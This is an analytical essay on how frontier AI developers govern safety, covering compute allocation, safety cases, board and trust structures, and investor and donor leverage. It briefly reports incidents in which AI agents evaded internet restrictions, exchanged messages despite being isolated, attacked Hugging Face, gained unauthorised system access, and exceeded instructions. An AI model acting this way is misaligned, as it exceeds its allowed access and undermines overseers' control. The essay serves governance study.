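A rule could instead cap capability research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which capability research falls from 66% to 20% of a company's compute, with 51% going to customers. A cap limits the riskiest work directly and lets the company earn money from the freed chips. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would give companies incentives to move resources out of the riskiest research only after automated AI research crossed a danger threshold. They aren't certain that slowing down would do more good than harm.

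### What counts as safety spending

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that developers disclose how they allocate compute, and gives a snapshot of the company's own allocation. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, and research driven by AI itself used about 12%.

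Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reads the numbers differently, reporting that 6% to 12% of computing resources went to safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. EconoTimes is more specific about what each number measures, so 6% is probably the better figure for safety. But this is Anthropic's own estimate for a single week, and two news organisations disagreed on its meaning. If it is right, Anthropic would have to increase safety's share more than fivefold to reach a third.

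The share of a developer's resources that goes to safety can look very different depending on whether one counts money, staff or compute. OpenAI promised a fifth of its 2023 compute to a problem on which its main team had only about 25 people. Security work, by contrast, can take hundreds of engineers and relatively few chips. Counting chips is also imprecise, since an old chip does far less work in an hour than a new one.

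It is also unclear which spending counts as safety spending. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used to run the models it monitors (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). OpenAI could count this as safety spending or as an ordinary cost of running powerful models. Counting it as safety spending would raise the safety share of its budget without any new research projects. Locked-down computing clusters protect dangerous models from theft by criminals, but they also protect trade secrets, so a company that cared only about profit would pay for some of them.

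A developer under pressure to meet a target for safety spending would have a strong incentive to define safety work broadly. Tech Brew reported that Altman told the New Yorker OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", and a company could count many kinds of work as safety-adjacent.

Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job that runs on their chips, including the chip-hours, the user and the model. Each job would go into a category such as research, monitoring or serving customers, and auditors would check the records. They argue that companies determined to cheat could defeat this basic method, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error would matter little for a rule that cut capability research from 66% to 20%, but it could easily exceed a safety share as small as Anthropic's.

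Even an accurate audit would measure only what a company spends on safety. A company could spend a third of its research budget on safety and learn nothing useful, or find a serious flaw with a small team and fix it cheaply. It therefore makes more sense to judge a developer by whether its model meets a required condition than by the size of its safety budget.

### Safety cases before training

OpenAI proposed a gated budget of this kind in September 2026 for reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are detailed arguments, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. Aviation and nuclear power already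 use safety cases, but OpenAI acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI.

The journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how oversight of a training run would work. The team responsible for the run writes a safety case, and someone from outside that team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review both documents, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds in time to a priority alert during training, the run pauses automatically.

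These rules could make a threat to stop training more credible. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 40% chance of vetoing an unsafe run. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one veto is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. But they work for the same company, read the same documents and face the same competitors, so they will often make the same mistake. If they always agreed, the chance would be 40%. The automatic pause doesn't require anyone to have the courage to veto a run, but it works only if the monitors notice the problem.

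OpenAI had already started writing safety cases when it published the proposal. Altman said on 14 September that the company wrote them before frontier RL runs it expected to make a model significantly more capable, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. Later that month, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Either the company had no safety case for that run, or it had one that didn't prevent the breach.

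The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines also leave out how a company uses a model after training. OpenAI has since described a wider set of checks in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which says that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public.

Decisions like these have disrupted OpenAI's model development. In August it stopped RL training of models meant for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer. In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had performed worse than its predecessor on tests of honesty and often exceeded its instructions. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubted that the safety-case plan would be enough but thought that OpenAI would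 be "miles ahead" of current practice if it fully carried out the plan.

There is also evidence that executives have put release dates ahead of safety work. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times story in DT Next, reports that two employees warned top executives that new models were poorly monitored during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company took such concerns seriously but needed to move faster.

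Senior people at the same company hold the new vetoes, and the company could rewrite the guidelines whenever it liked. According to 卜, the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt releases, would be able to read the safety cases, and auditors would have enough access to check them. That access would help auditors detect problems but wouldn't give them the power to stop a training run. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, covers models the company has released and only some risks from models it uses internally, so a half-trained model would mostly fall outside it.

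On 30 November, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed that other developers also show they have sufficient safeguards before their models cross successive capability thresholds, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They argued that OpenAI had lost ground to its rivals by pausing alone and that common standards would remove this disadvantage.

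InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence but left open how anyone would enforce them. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that developers' scores are hard to compare, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's scores because they come from its internal code.

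### Moving engineers to safety and security

Anthropic tried something close to a gated budget, but with staff instead of money. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 31 August, describes a company-wide effort to improve security that began in early April 2026. Anthropic temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, sent some researchers to work on safeguards and security, and stopped developing most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

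The blog thezvi puts Anthropic's headcount at about 5,300 at the end of September, so the 150 engineers were a little under 3% of the company. That share probably understates the pressure on managers, because product teams couldn't resume normal work until they met the criteria. OpenAI did something similar after the Hugging Face attack. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Brockman said the company had paused 25% of its production engineering projects while engineers worked on security.

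In April Anthropic also froze changes to its RL environments, the simulated tasks on which its models train, for about a month. Its staff flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments then in use, and every repaired environment had to pass a new review before being used in another training run. But some human reviewers dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

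The security effort also missed an important weakness, even though it had reassigned a great many people. In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests in an outside company's environment, which someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Anthropic acknowledged that its spring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

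On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January and was moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security and related projects. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei called the six-week delay substantial in an industry where only a few months often separate the leading American companies. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

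KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company announced the delay 11 days later. By then investors had paid for their shares, and anyone who disliked the delay could only sell to someone else. Anthropic was therefore in an unusually good position to hold back a training run. A developer that still had to raise money for its next year of computing might have found this much harder.

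Nobody outside Anthropic could have ordered the delay or the transfers, or can make the company keep to its new standards in January. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They should be able to tell whether the company skipped a step, but they won't control its chips. Mathur reports that Amodei has asked for legislation that goes further and would let regulators block internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases.

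## What a board's legal powers are worth when investors hold the money

Until legislators let regulators block training runs, the power to stop one belongs mainly to the developer's own board. The board can also dismiss the chief executive or refuse to release a model. This formal control doesn't depend on who funds the company. But an investor with no votes can make these powers expensive to use by withholding money the company needs, and the board may have to give way if the company can't absorb the loss.

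### OpenAI in November 2023

On paper, OpenAI's investors had almost no say over the company in 2023. A charity's board controlled it, and investors elected none of the directors. In its agreement with them, the company advised viewing an investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had promised about $13 billion but had no board seat.

On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he left the company that evening. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft heard the news minutes before the public did.

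On Saturday investors pressed the board to take Altman back. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation earlier that year. The sale was now in doubt. Semafor reported that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the $10 billion Microsoft had promised in January, and that a large part of the investment was cloud computing. Microsoft therefore still held much of the money and computing power OpenAI was counting on.

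Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed and the board hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. He also said Microsoft remained committed to its partnership with OpenAI.

By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman unless the board reinstated him and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats. Elon Musk later alleged in a lawsuit that Altman had picked some of their replacements with Microsoft's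 blessing.

Weiss notes that commentators often use this episode to argue that pressure from stakeholders can make formal control nearly meaningless. The order of events suggests that employees did more than investors to reverse the board's decision. Investors had been objecting since Saturday, but the board still hired a new chief executive on Sunday and gave way only after the employees' letter. OpenAI could have looked for other investors while it spent the cash it had, but it couldn't have replaced nearly all of its staff.

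The two kinds of leverage are hard to separate completely, because Microsoft's money made the employees' threat more credible. Employees with a job waiting for them risked little by quitting, and those who hoped to sell shares had a financial reason to want Altman back. Microsoft never publicly threatened to withhold the rest of its investment, but its offer to hire everyone may have put more pressure on the board than such a threat could have.

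*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal. So investors helped to overrule a board that no longer trusted its chief executive, not one that was trying to stop a dangerous model.

A board's power to replace executives matters for safety because directors depend on executives to tell them about it. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who lost their seats on OpenAI's board, testified in Musk's case against the company that "we did not have a high degree of confidence that we were informed", Courthouse News reported. If directors can't rely on what executives tell them and can't replace those executives, they are unlikely to notice a dangerous model, let alone stop it.

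### A board that wants only what is best for society

Even a board with no interest in profit can give in to an investor for good reasons. Weiss shows this with an early-stage startup that is short of cash and about to finish its first product. The directors care only about the product's net value to society, V. A safety feature would raise V by 10 but make the product somewhat less profitable. The investor doesn't care about V and threatens to withhold all further funding unless the company releases the product immediately, without the feature. Without the funding, the company would close, which Weiss counts as V = 0.

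| Value without the feature (V) | Value with it | Board under no pressure | Board under pressure | Cost of the pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Releases nothing: 0 | Releases nothing: 0 | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Adds the feature and releases: 5 | Lets the company close: 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Adds the feature and releases: 15 | Releases without the feature: 5 | 10 |

If the product's value to society without the safety feature is −15, it is harmful even with the feature, so the directors would never have released it and the investors' threat changes nothing. If the value is −5, the directors refuse to release the product without the feature and the company closes, so society loses a safe version worth 5. If the value is 5, the directors release the product without the feature, because a less safe product is still better than none, and society loses the full 10 that the feature would have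 added.

More generally, a board under no pressure achieves the higher of V + 10 and 0, while a board under pressure achieves the higher of V and 0. The difference is the loss caused by the pressure. It reaches its maximum of 10 whenever the product would do more good than harm without the feature. Outsiders would find this loss hard to notice because they would see only a useful product on sale.

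Weiss concludes that directors who give in to investors may be making the best of a weak bargaining position, and aren't necessarily corrupt or insincere. Only "fundamentalists", who want to minimise risk above all else, could ignore such pressure completely, and he thinks they would harm society by giving up products that do more good than harm. In his view, public-minded people with formal control still don't control every strategic decision, and investors may gain no new influence if that formal control is taken away.

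The example leaves out the possibility that the investor may be bluffing, since carrying out the threat would wipe out the investor's own stake. Let q again be the chance that the investor follows through. When V is 5, giving in is worth 5 to society and refusing is worth 15 × (1 − q) on average, so the directors should refuse if q is below two thirds. When V is −5, they should add the feature whatever q is, because the worst outcome is closure, which they already prefer to releasing a harmful product.

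The same calculation implies that investors can more easily pressure directors who expect their product to do enormous good, such as those who believe their next model will cure diseases. If V is 90, giving in is worth 90 and refusing is worth 100 × (1 − q), so the directors should refuse only if q is below 10%. The more good they think the product will do, the less they will want to risk losing it over a safety feature.

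Weiss may also be too quick to dismiss stubborn directors. An investor who knows that a board will never give in gains nothing by making a threat and would lose its stake by carrying one out. Society might then keep the useful product and get the feature as well. This works only if the investor believes in the board's resolve before making the threat and would rather back down than lose its money.

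OpenAI's directors seem to have tried something like this in 2023. According to the employees' letter, the directors told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". But Microsoft was ready to hire the staff, so destroying OpenAI wouldn't have ended their work.

Rivals can weaken a board's position in the same way. If the startup's closure sent its engineers to a more reckless competitor, society might end up at −6 instead of 0. Directors who wanted the best for society would then release the product worth −5, which they would refuse to do in Weiss's version. The pressure would leave society worse off by 10 instead of 5.

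Directors also may not know what V is. Weiss points out that a startup's founders usually understand its technology much better than even well-qualified outside directors do. Outside directors who suspect the founders' motives may block a safe product, and in that case an investor's impatience could do some good. He accepts that disinterested directors have fewer conflicts of interest but doubts that this alone makes them better judges of risk.

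### Financing terms and OpenAI's restructuring

Investors can also write conditions into a contract before they pay. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, reportedly on terms that let the investors turn their money into debt if the company didn't restructure as a for-profit within two years. OpenAI would then have owed the money back regardless of how the business did.

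In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to restructure. According to Weiss, the plan would have moved control of the business from the charity to the for-profit company and reportedly removed the limits on investors' returns.

SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, set another deadline in 2025, with more money at stake. It agreed to lead a $40 billion round, with $10 billion due first and $30 billion later, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. Anyone could see whether OpenAI had met this condition, and SoftBank could enforce it by paying less, without threatening to ruin the company. OpenAI's managers had little to lose from the restructuring, since the charity was the one giving up its control and its claim on profits above the limits.

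The investors got much of what they wanted. In October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation with no limits on returns, and the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a 26% stake. But under terms that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had negotiated, the foundation also kept the power to appoint and remove every director of the company, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt releases. SoftBank still paid the rest of its investment in December, so it seems to have cared more about returns than about who appointed the directors.

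Not For Private Gain (2026), a report from a group that had campaigned against the restructuring, calls the restructuring a major loss for the public but says the foundation kept its authority over safety. That authority might not survive OpenAI's planned listing unchanged. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares at a reasonable valuation, one critic quoted in Fortune (2026) wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

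### How OpenAI's safety committee has used its powers

The best evidence that formal control still works at OpenAI comes from Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor who chairs its Safety and Security Committee. He testified in Musk's case that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for more information had delayed models on many other occasions. According to Not For Private Gain, he also said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

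This is better evidence than a written policy, because the committee used its powers and the company complied. But Kolter was describing his own committee's work, and the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or why. A week's delay might have made little difference to OpenAI. The lack of pushback could mean that executives accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has asked only for delays they would accept.

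The SSC's role before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is less clear. OpenAI's agents, which the company had meant to isolate from one another, had been exchanging messages since 12 May. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the attack began on 11 July.

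Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the SSC about these earlier failures. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation into the attack. But the committee's power to halt a release would not have helped in June, because the company was still testing the models internally. The committee's authority also covers safety practices during development, so it may have had the power to intervene, but it could hardly have done so if nobody had told it what was happening. In that case, its oversight could have failed without any pressure from investors.

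The agreements with the attorneys general also require directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions. OpenAI hasn't said publicly which decisions this covers. Even where the rule clearly applies, it offers less protection from investors than it appears to. The directors in Weiss's example already ignore the investor's returns, and they give in because society would lose a useful product if the company closed. An OpenAI director could likewise argue in good faith that losing $20 billion would damage the mission.

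Stokel-Walker reports that the committee also has to step in if it wants to change a decision, because Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of charity law, told him that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

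OpenAI has taken some steps to separate the two boards. Kolter sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. But in the preceding months, OpenAI had appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Not For Private Gain notes that both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

### Anthropic after its listing

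Anthropic has tried to limit investors' influence by letting a trust choose most of its directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) as the company's main addition to the basic form of a public benefit corporation. The trust can appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors through a single Class T share, which has no expiry date.

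The seven founders control most other votes through another single share. This Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Issuing new shares can't dilute it. Investors who bought Class A shares in the November listing split the remaining 49.9% with other Class A holders. According to the prospectus, Class A shareholders generally can't affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

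The founders own far less of the company than they control. Financial Express lists holdings that add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options, or roughly a tenth of the company. At the listing price, each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion. Each has pledged to give away 80% of it, which would leave about $4 billion. They therefore have a large personal interest in Anthropic's share price, although they could sell or give away nearly all their shares without losing the Class F vote.

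Public investors can decide a vote when the founders disagree. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share. If a majority can't agree, the share's votes follow the split among Class A shares. If three founders favoured a proposal, three opposed it and one abstained, the other shareholders would decide. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. After that, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

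The trustees have much less direct power over safety than OpenAI's SSC. They can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, though they can appoint directors who would. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus also denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. If they objected to a model's release, they would have to persuade or replace the directors, and the model might be released before they could do so.

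The trustees also might not notice a dangerous model. In October 2026 they were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with one seat empty. The blogger thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The board has a safety and risk committee, but in October its members were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Weiss's doubts about outside directors' technical knowledge seem to apply here.

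The trust had also left one of its board seats empty since a director resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that in early October, before the listing, the trust's appointees filled three of the six occupied seats, and the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. He could therefore have prevailed over all three of the trust's directors if the other two had sided with him. The trust could have prevented this by filling the empty seat.

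On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders can also overrule the trust if the employees support them. Non-founder employees vote on certain protected matters through Class E shares, which they hold almost entirely in proportion to the Anthropic shares they have pledged to charity.

Earlier versions gave this role to shareholders in general. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post, quotes the company's description of a "failsafe" that let large enough supermajorities of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. A paper that Fortune described in June 2026 still attributed such a power to a supermajority of investors. In October, loops found no such override in the charter and inferred that it must be in the trust's agreement, which wasn't public. If thezvi is right about the prospectus, the people the trust is supposed to check now have much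 more say in any decision to overrule it.

In November 2023 OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to defeat their board. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat if the trust's directors dismissed Amodei, but they might also be able to join the founders and outvote the trust. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees might either protect the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

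### Who benefits from large cash reserves

The investor in Weiss's example would have little hope of moving Anthropic's board. The company has so much cash that no single investor could force it to close by withholding money, so directors who wanted to add the safety feature could do so. Anthropic has also warned shareholders that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

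But the example assumes that the directors want what is best for society. The same reserves would protect managers who wanted to leave the feature out. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers with more cash than they can profitably invest tend to waste it, because they don't have to justify their plans to anyone outside the company. He thought debt could limit this waste, since managers must make the payments. Anthropic's very large computing bills put some financial pressure on its managers, but suppliers want to be paid whether or not a model is safe.

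Anthropic's reserves have therefore removed one obstacle to caution, but they don't give anyone a reason to be cautious. Its founders delayed a training run in November 2026 without having to ask investors, and they could have brought one forward just as easily. Only the directors could have stopped them, and there is no public record of the directors appointed by the trust overruling the founders on safety.

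OpenAI has nearly the opposite combination. Its safety committee has explicit power to halt releases, but the company still needs investors' money. If the committee halted an important model in the middle of a funding round, new investors could demand a lower price. The committee would then have to decide how much a smaller budget would harm OpenAI's mission, knowing that its figures came from executives who wanted to release the model.

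## Investors and donors who want more safety

OpenAI's safety committee would have an easier job if the company's new investors wanted caution too. Several early backers of OpenAI and Anthropic gave money because they feared what advanced AI might do. Funders like these can press for safety by setting conditions before they pay, taking a seat on the board, voting or campaigning afterwards, or refusing to invest and selling any shares they already have.

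### Musk's gifts to OpenAI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a charity in 2015 and gave it $38 million over several years. By 2017 the founders were convinced they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk wanted control, the others refused, and he left the board in 2018. OpenAI announced at the time that it was "broadening our base of funders". Between 2019 and 2023 Microsoft invested $13 billion, more than 300 times what Musk had given. Musk's money might have won him concessions in 2016, when OpenAI was a small charity, but by 2023 OpenAI could easily do without it.

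Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which would oblige the company to use the money for an agreed public purpose. He claimed that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had broken that trust by building a business that enriched insiders. He asked the court to move up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, remove both men and dismantle the for-profit company. If he had won, a donor would have gained far more power over OpenAI than any of its investors had.

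OpenAI's lawyers replied that the money had come without conditions. One of them, Sarah Eddy, argued that Musk therefore "does not have a charitable trust to enforce". They also said that he had supported a for-profit arm himself and was suing to hurt a competitor of xAI, the AI company he launched in 2023.

The court never decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust or whether Microsoft had helped, because it found that Musk had sued too late. Nine jurors reached that verdict on 18 May 2026 after deliberating for less than two hours. The jury was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was free to ignore its verdict, but she accepted it and dismissed the claims. Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman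 Feud Latest* (2026) gives the resulting cut-off dates as August 2021 and August 2022. Musk said he had understood what OpenAI was becoming only in 2023, but the jurors didn't accept this.

Musk promised to appeal, but he couldn't do so immediately because his competition claims in the same case were still open. On 19 May he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. By mid-August she hadn't entered one and he hadn't filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026). She had also appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute. xAI's appeal against OpenAI is a separate case about trade secrets.

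*Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge suggested Musk's own appeal may be difficult, because the date by which he should have known about the alleged breach is a question of fact and she saw plenty of evidence for the jury's answer. The advisory jury adds some uncertainty. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that advisory verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court.

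The dismissal doesn't settle whether a founder's emails and conversations about a charity's purpose can bind the charity as a written condition would, or whether OpenAI's restructuring broke any such promise. State attorneys general normally enforce charities' promises, and no appeal court has used this case to decide when a donor may do so instead.

Musk's case against OpenAI shows that a donor can't rely on suing years later. OpenAI changed gradually, with a for-profit arm in 2019, a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023 and a new corporate structure in 2025. A donor may not have much of a case at the first sign of such a change, but may run out of time to sue by waiting until it is obvious. Musk thinks the result will discourage charitable giving. But donors can protect themselves fairly easily by writing down what the charity must do and paying in instalments. With terms like that,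 Musk could at least have stopped paying without having to prove anything in court, though OpenAI could still have turned to Microsoft.

### Open Philanthropy's seat on the board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, at $10 million a year. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and jointly oversee safety and governance work with one other director.

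OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything, and got a board seat. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that the case for the grant rested on the partnership rather than on what the money would pay for. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and expected to argue for work on alignment, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

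The grant gave Open Philanthropy very little leverage, partly because of Open Philanthropy's own choices. It was often reluctant to provide too large a share of any organisation's funding, and it was comfortable with this grant because OpenAI had other large sources of money. With those other sources, OpenAI would not have been frightened by a threat to withhold the next $10 million. According to a comment in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, Altman's attitude at the time was that he would love to have Open Philanthropy involved but it could say no.

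Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if OpenAI didn't need the money from Open Philanthropy's grant, it must have been getting something else. He thought this was the endorsement of a funder known for worrying about AI risk. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. If he was right about the endorsement, Open Philanthropy had something OpenAI wanted, but OpenAI received most of its value on the day the grant was announced.

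Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties probably helped Karnofsky learn what was happening at OpenAI, which most funders struggle to do. They would also have made it more awkward for him to punish the company.

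After Musk left in 2018, Karnofsky was one of four directors. The other three, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, were co-founders, so he could raise objections but couldn't win a vote without them. In 2019 OpenAI created its for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft, more than 30 times the whole grant.

Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", which is hard to answer from outside. The comment about Altman's attitude also credits Karnofsky with "holding space for safety and governance concerns", but warns that it is hard to establish what difference any one director makes. Karnofsky has said the board seat let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time. He also accepts that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal, and some critics think OpenAI has done more harm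 than good by speeding it up.

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, became a director later that year, and in November 2023 she was one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman. Microsoft, which had no board seat, then helped reverse the vote. The grant's largest effect may have been to bring people close to OpenAI, though nobody can show that Toner joined because of it.

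### Anthropic's first backers

Another approach is to fund a developer whose founders already want to be careful, since they need little pressure from investors. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they feared it was not on a path to develop AI safely, according to WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and longtime donor to AI safety research, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested.

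Tallinn has described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He grants that it is fair for critics to ask why someone worried about AI would fund it. He replies that prominent AI founders raise money easily, so Anthropic would have found as much elsewhere, perhaps on better terms. He also argues that he can give more to safety work when he is richer, and that this work needs more money if AI advances quickly, which is when his shares should be worth most.

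The first point is a good defence against the charge that Tallinn sped AI up. But if Anthropic could have replaced him without losing anything, he had no leverage, because it could have safely ignored him. He does think the founders didn't want venture capitalists' interest in profit to heavily influence their early strategy, which suggests that they would have given something up to avoid those investors. He also finds it plausible, though he isn't sure, that having investors who shared the company's concerns helped it recruit.

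The computer scientist Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans and worried that owning shares would bias him in its favour. Tallinn says he also hesitated over signalling approval, but he can't see that the world would obviously be better if he had refused to invest.

One of Tallinn's critics argued that he should have considered what would happen if everyone who shared his concerns had refused to support Anthropic. Venture capitalists might have replaced the money, but Anthropic could also have lost much of the community that supported it and supplied its early staff. The critic accepted that by refusing, these people would have lost influence over Anthropic as well as their profits. Tallinn's defence is stronger for one investor's decision than for a whole movement's.

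Tallinn's plan to give away the profits also had a practical weakness, because shares in a private company are hard to sell. He conceded that his policy works badly if dangerous AI arrives soon. Anthropic's listing should solve most of this problem once early investors are free to sell.

A developer's careful choice of investors may not last either. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried also gave money to AI safety, later bought $500 million of non-voting Anthropic shares. FTX collapsed in 2022, and its administrators sold the shares to the highest bidders, including an investment company owned by Abu Dhabi.

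### Shareholder votes

Investors can still vote after a company has spent their money. *Exit versus Voice*, by Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2022), compares voting with selling shares and boycotting products. In its theoretical model, some companies harm outsiders and could stop at a cost, and investors care to varying degrees about other people. If most investors care even slightly, majority voting produces the best outcome for society. Selling and boycotts don't, unless everybody cares a great deal. If most investors are purely selfish, selling and boycotts do better than voting, though neither generally produces the best outcome.

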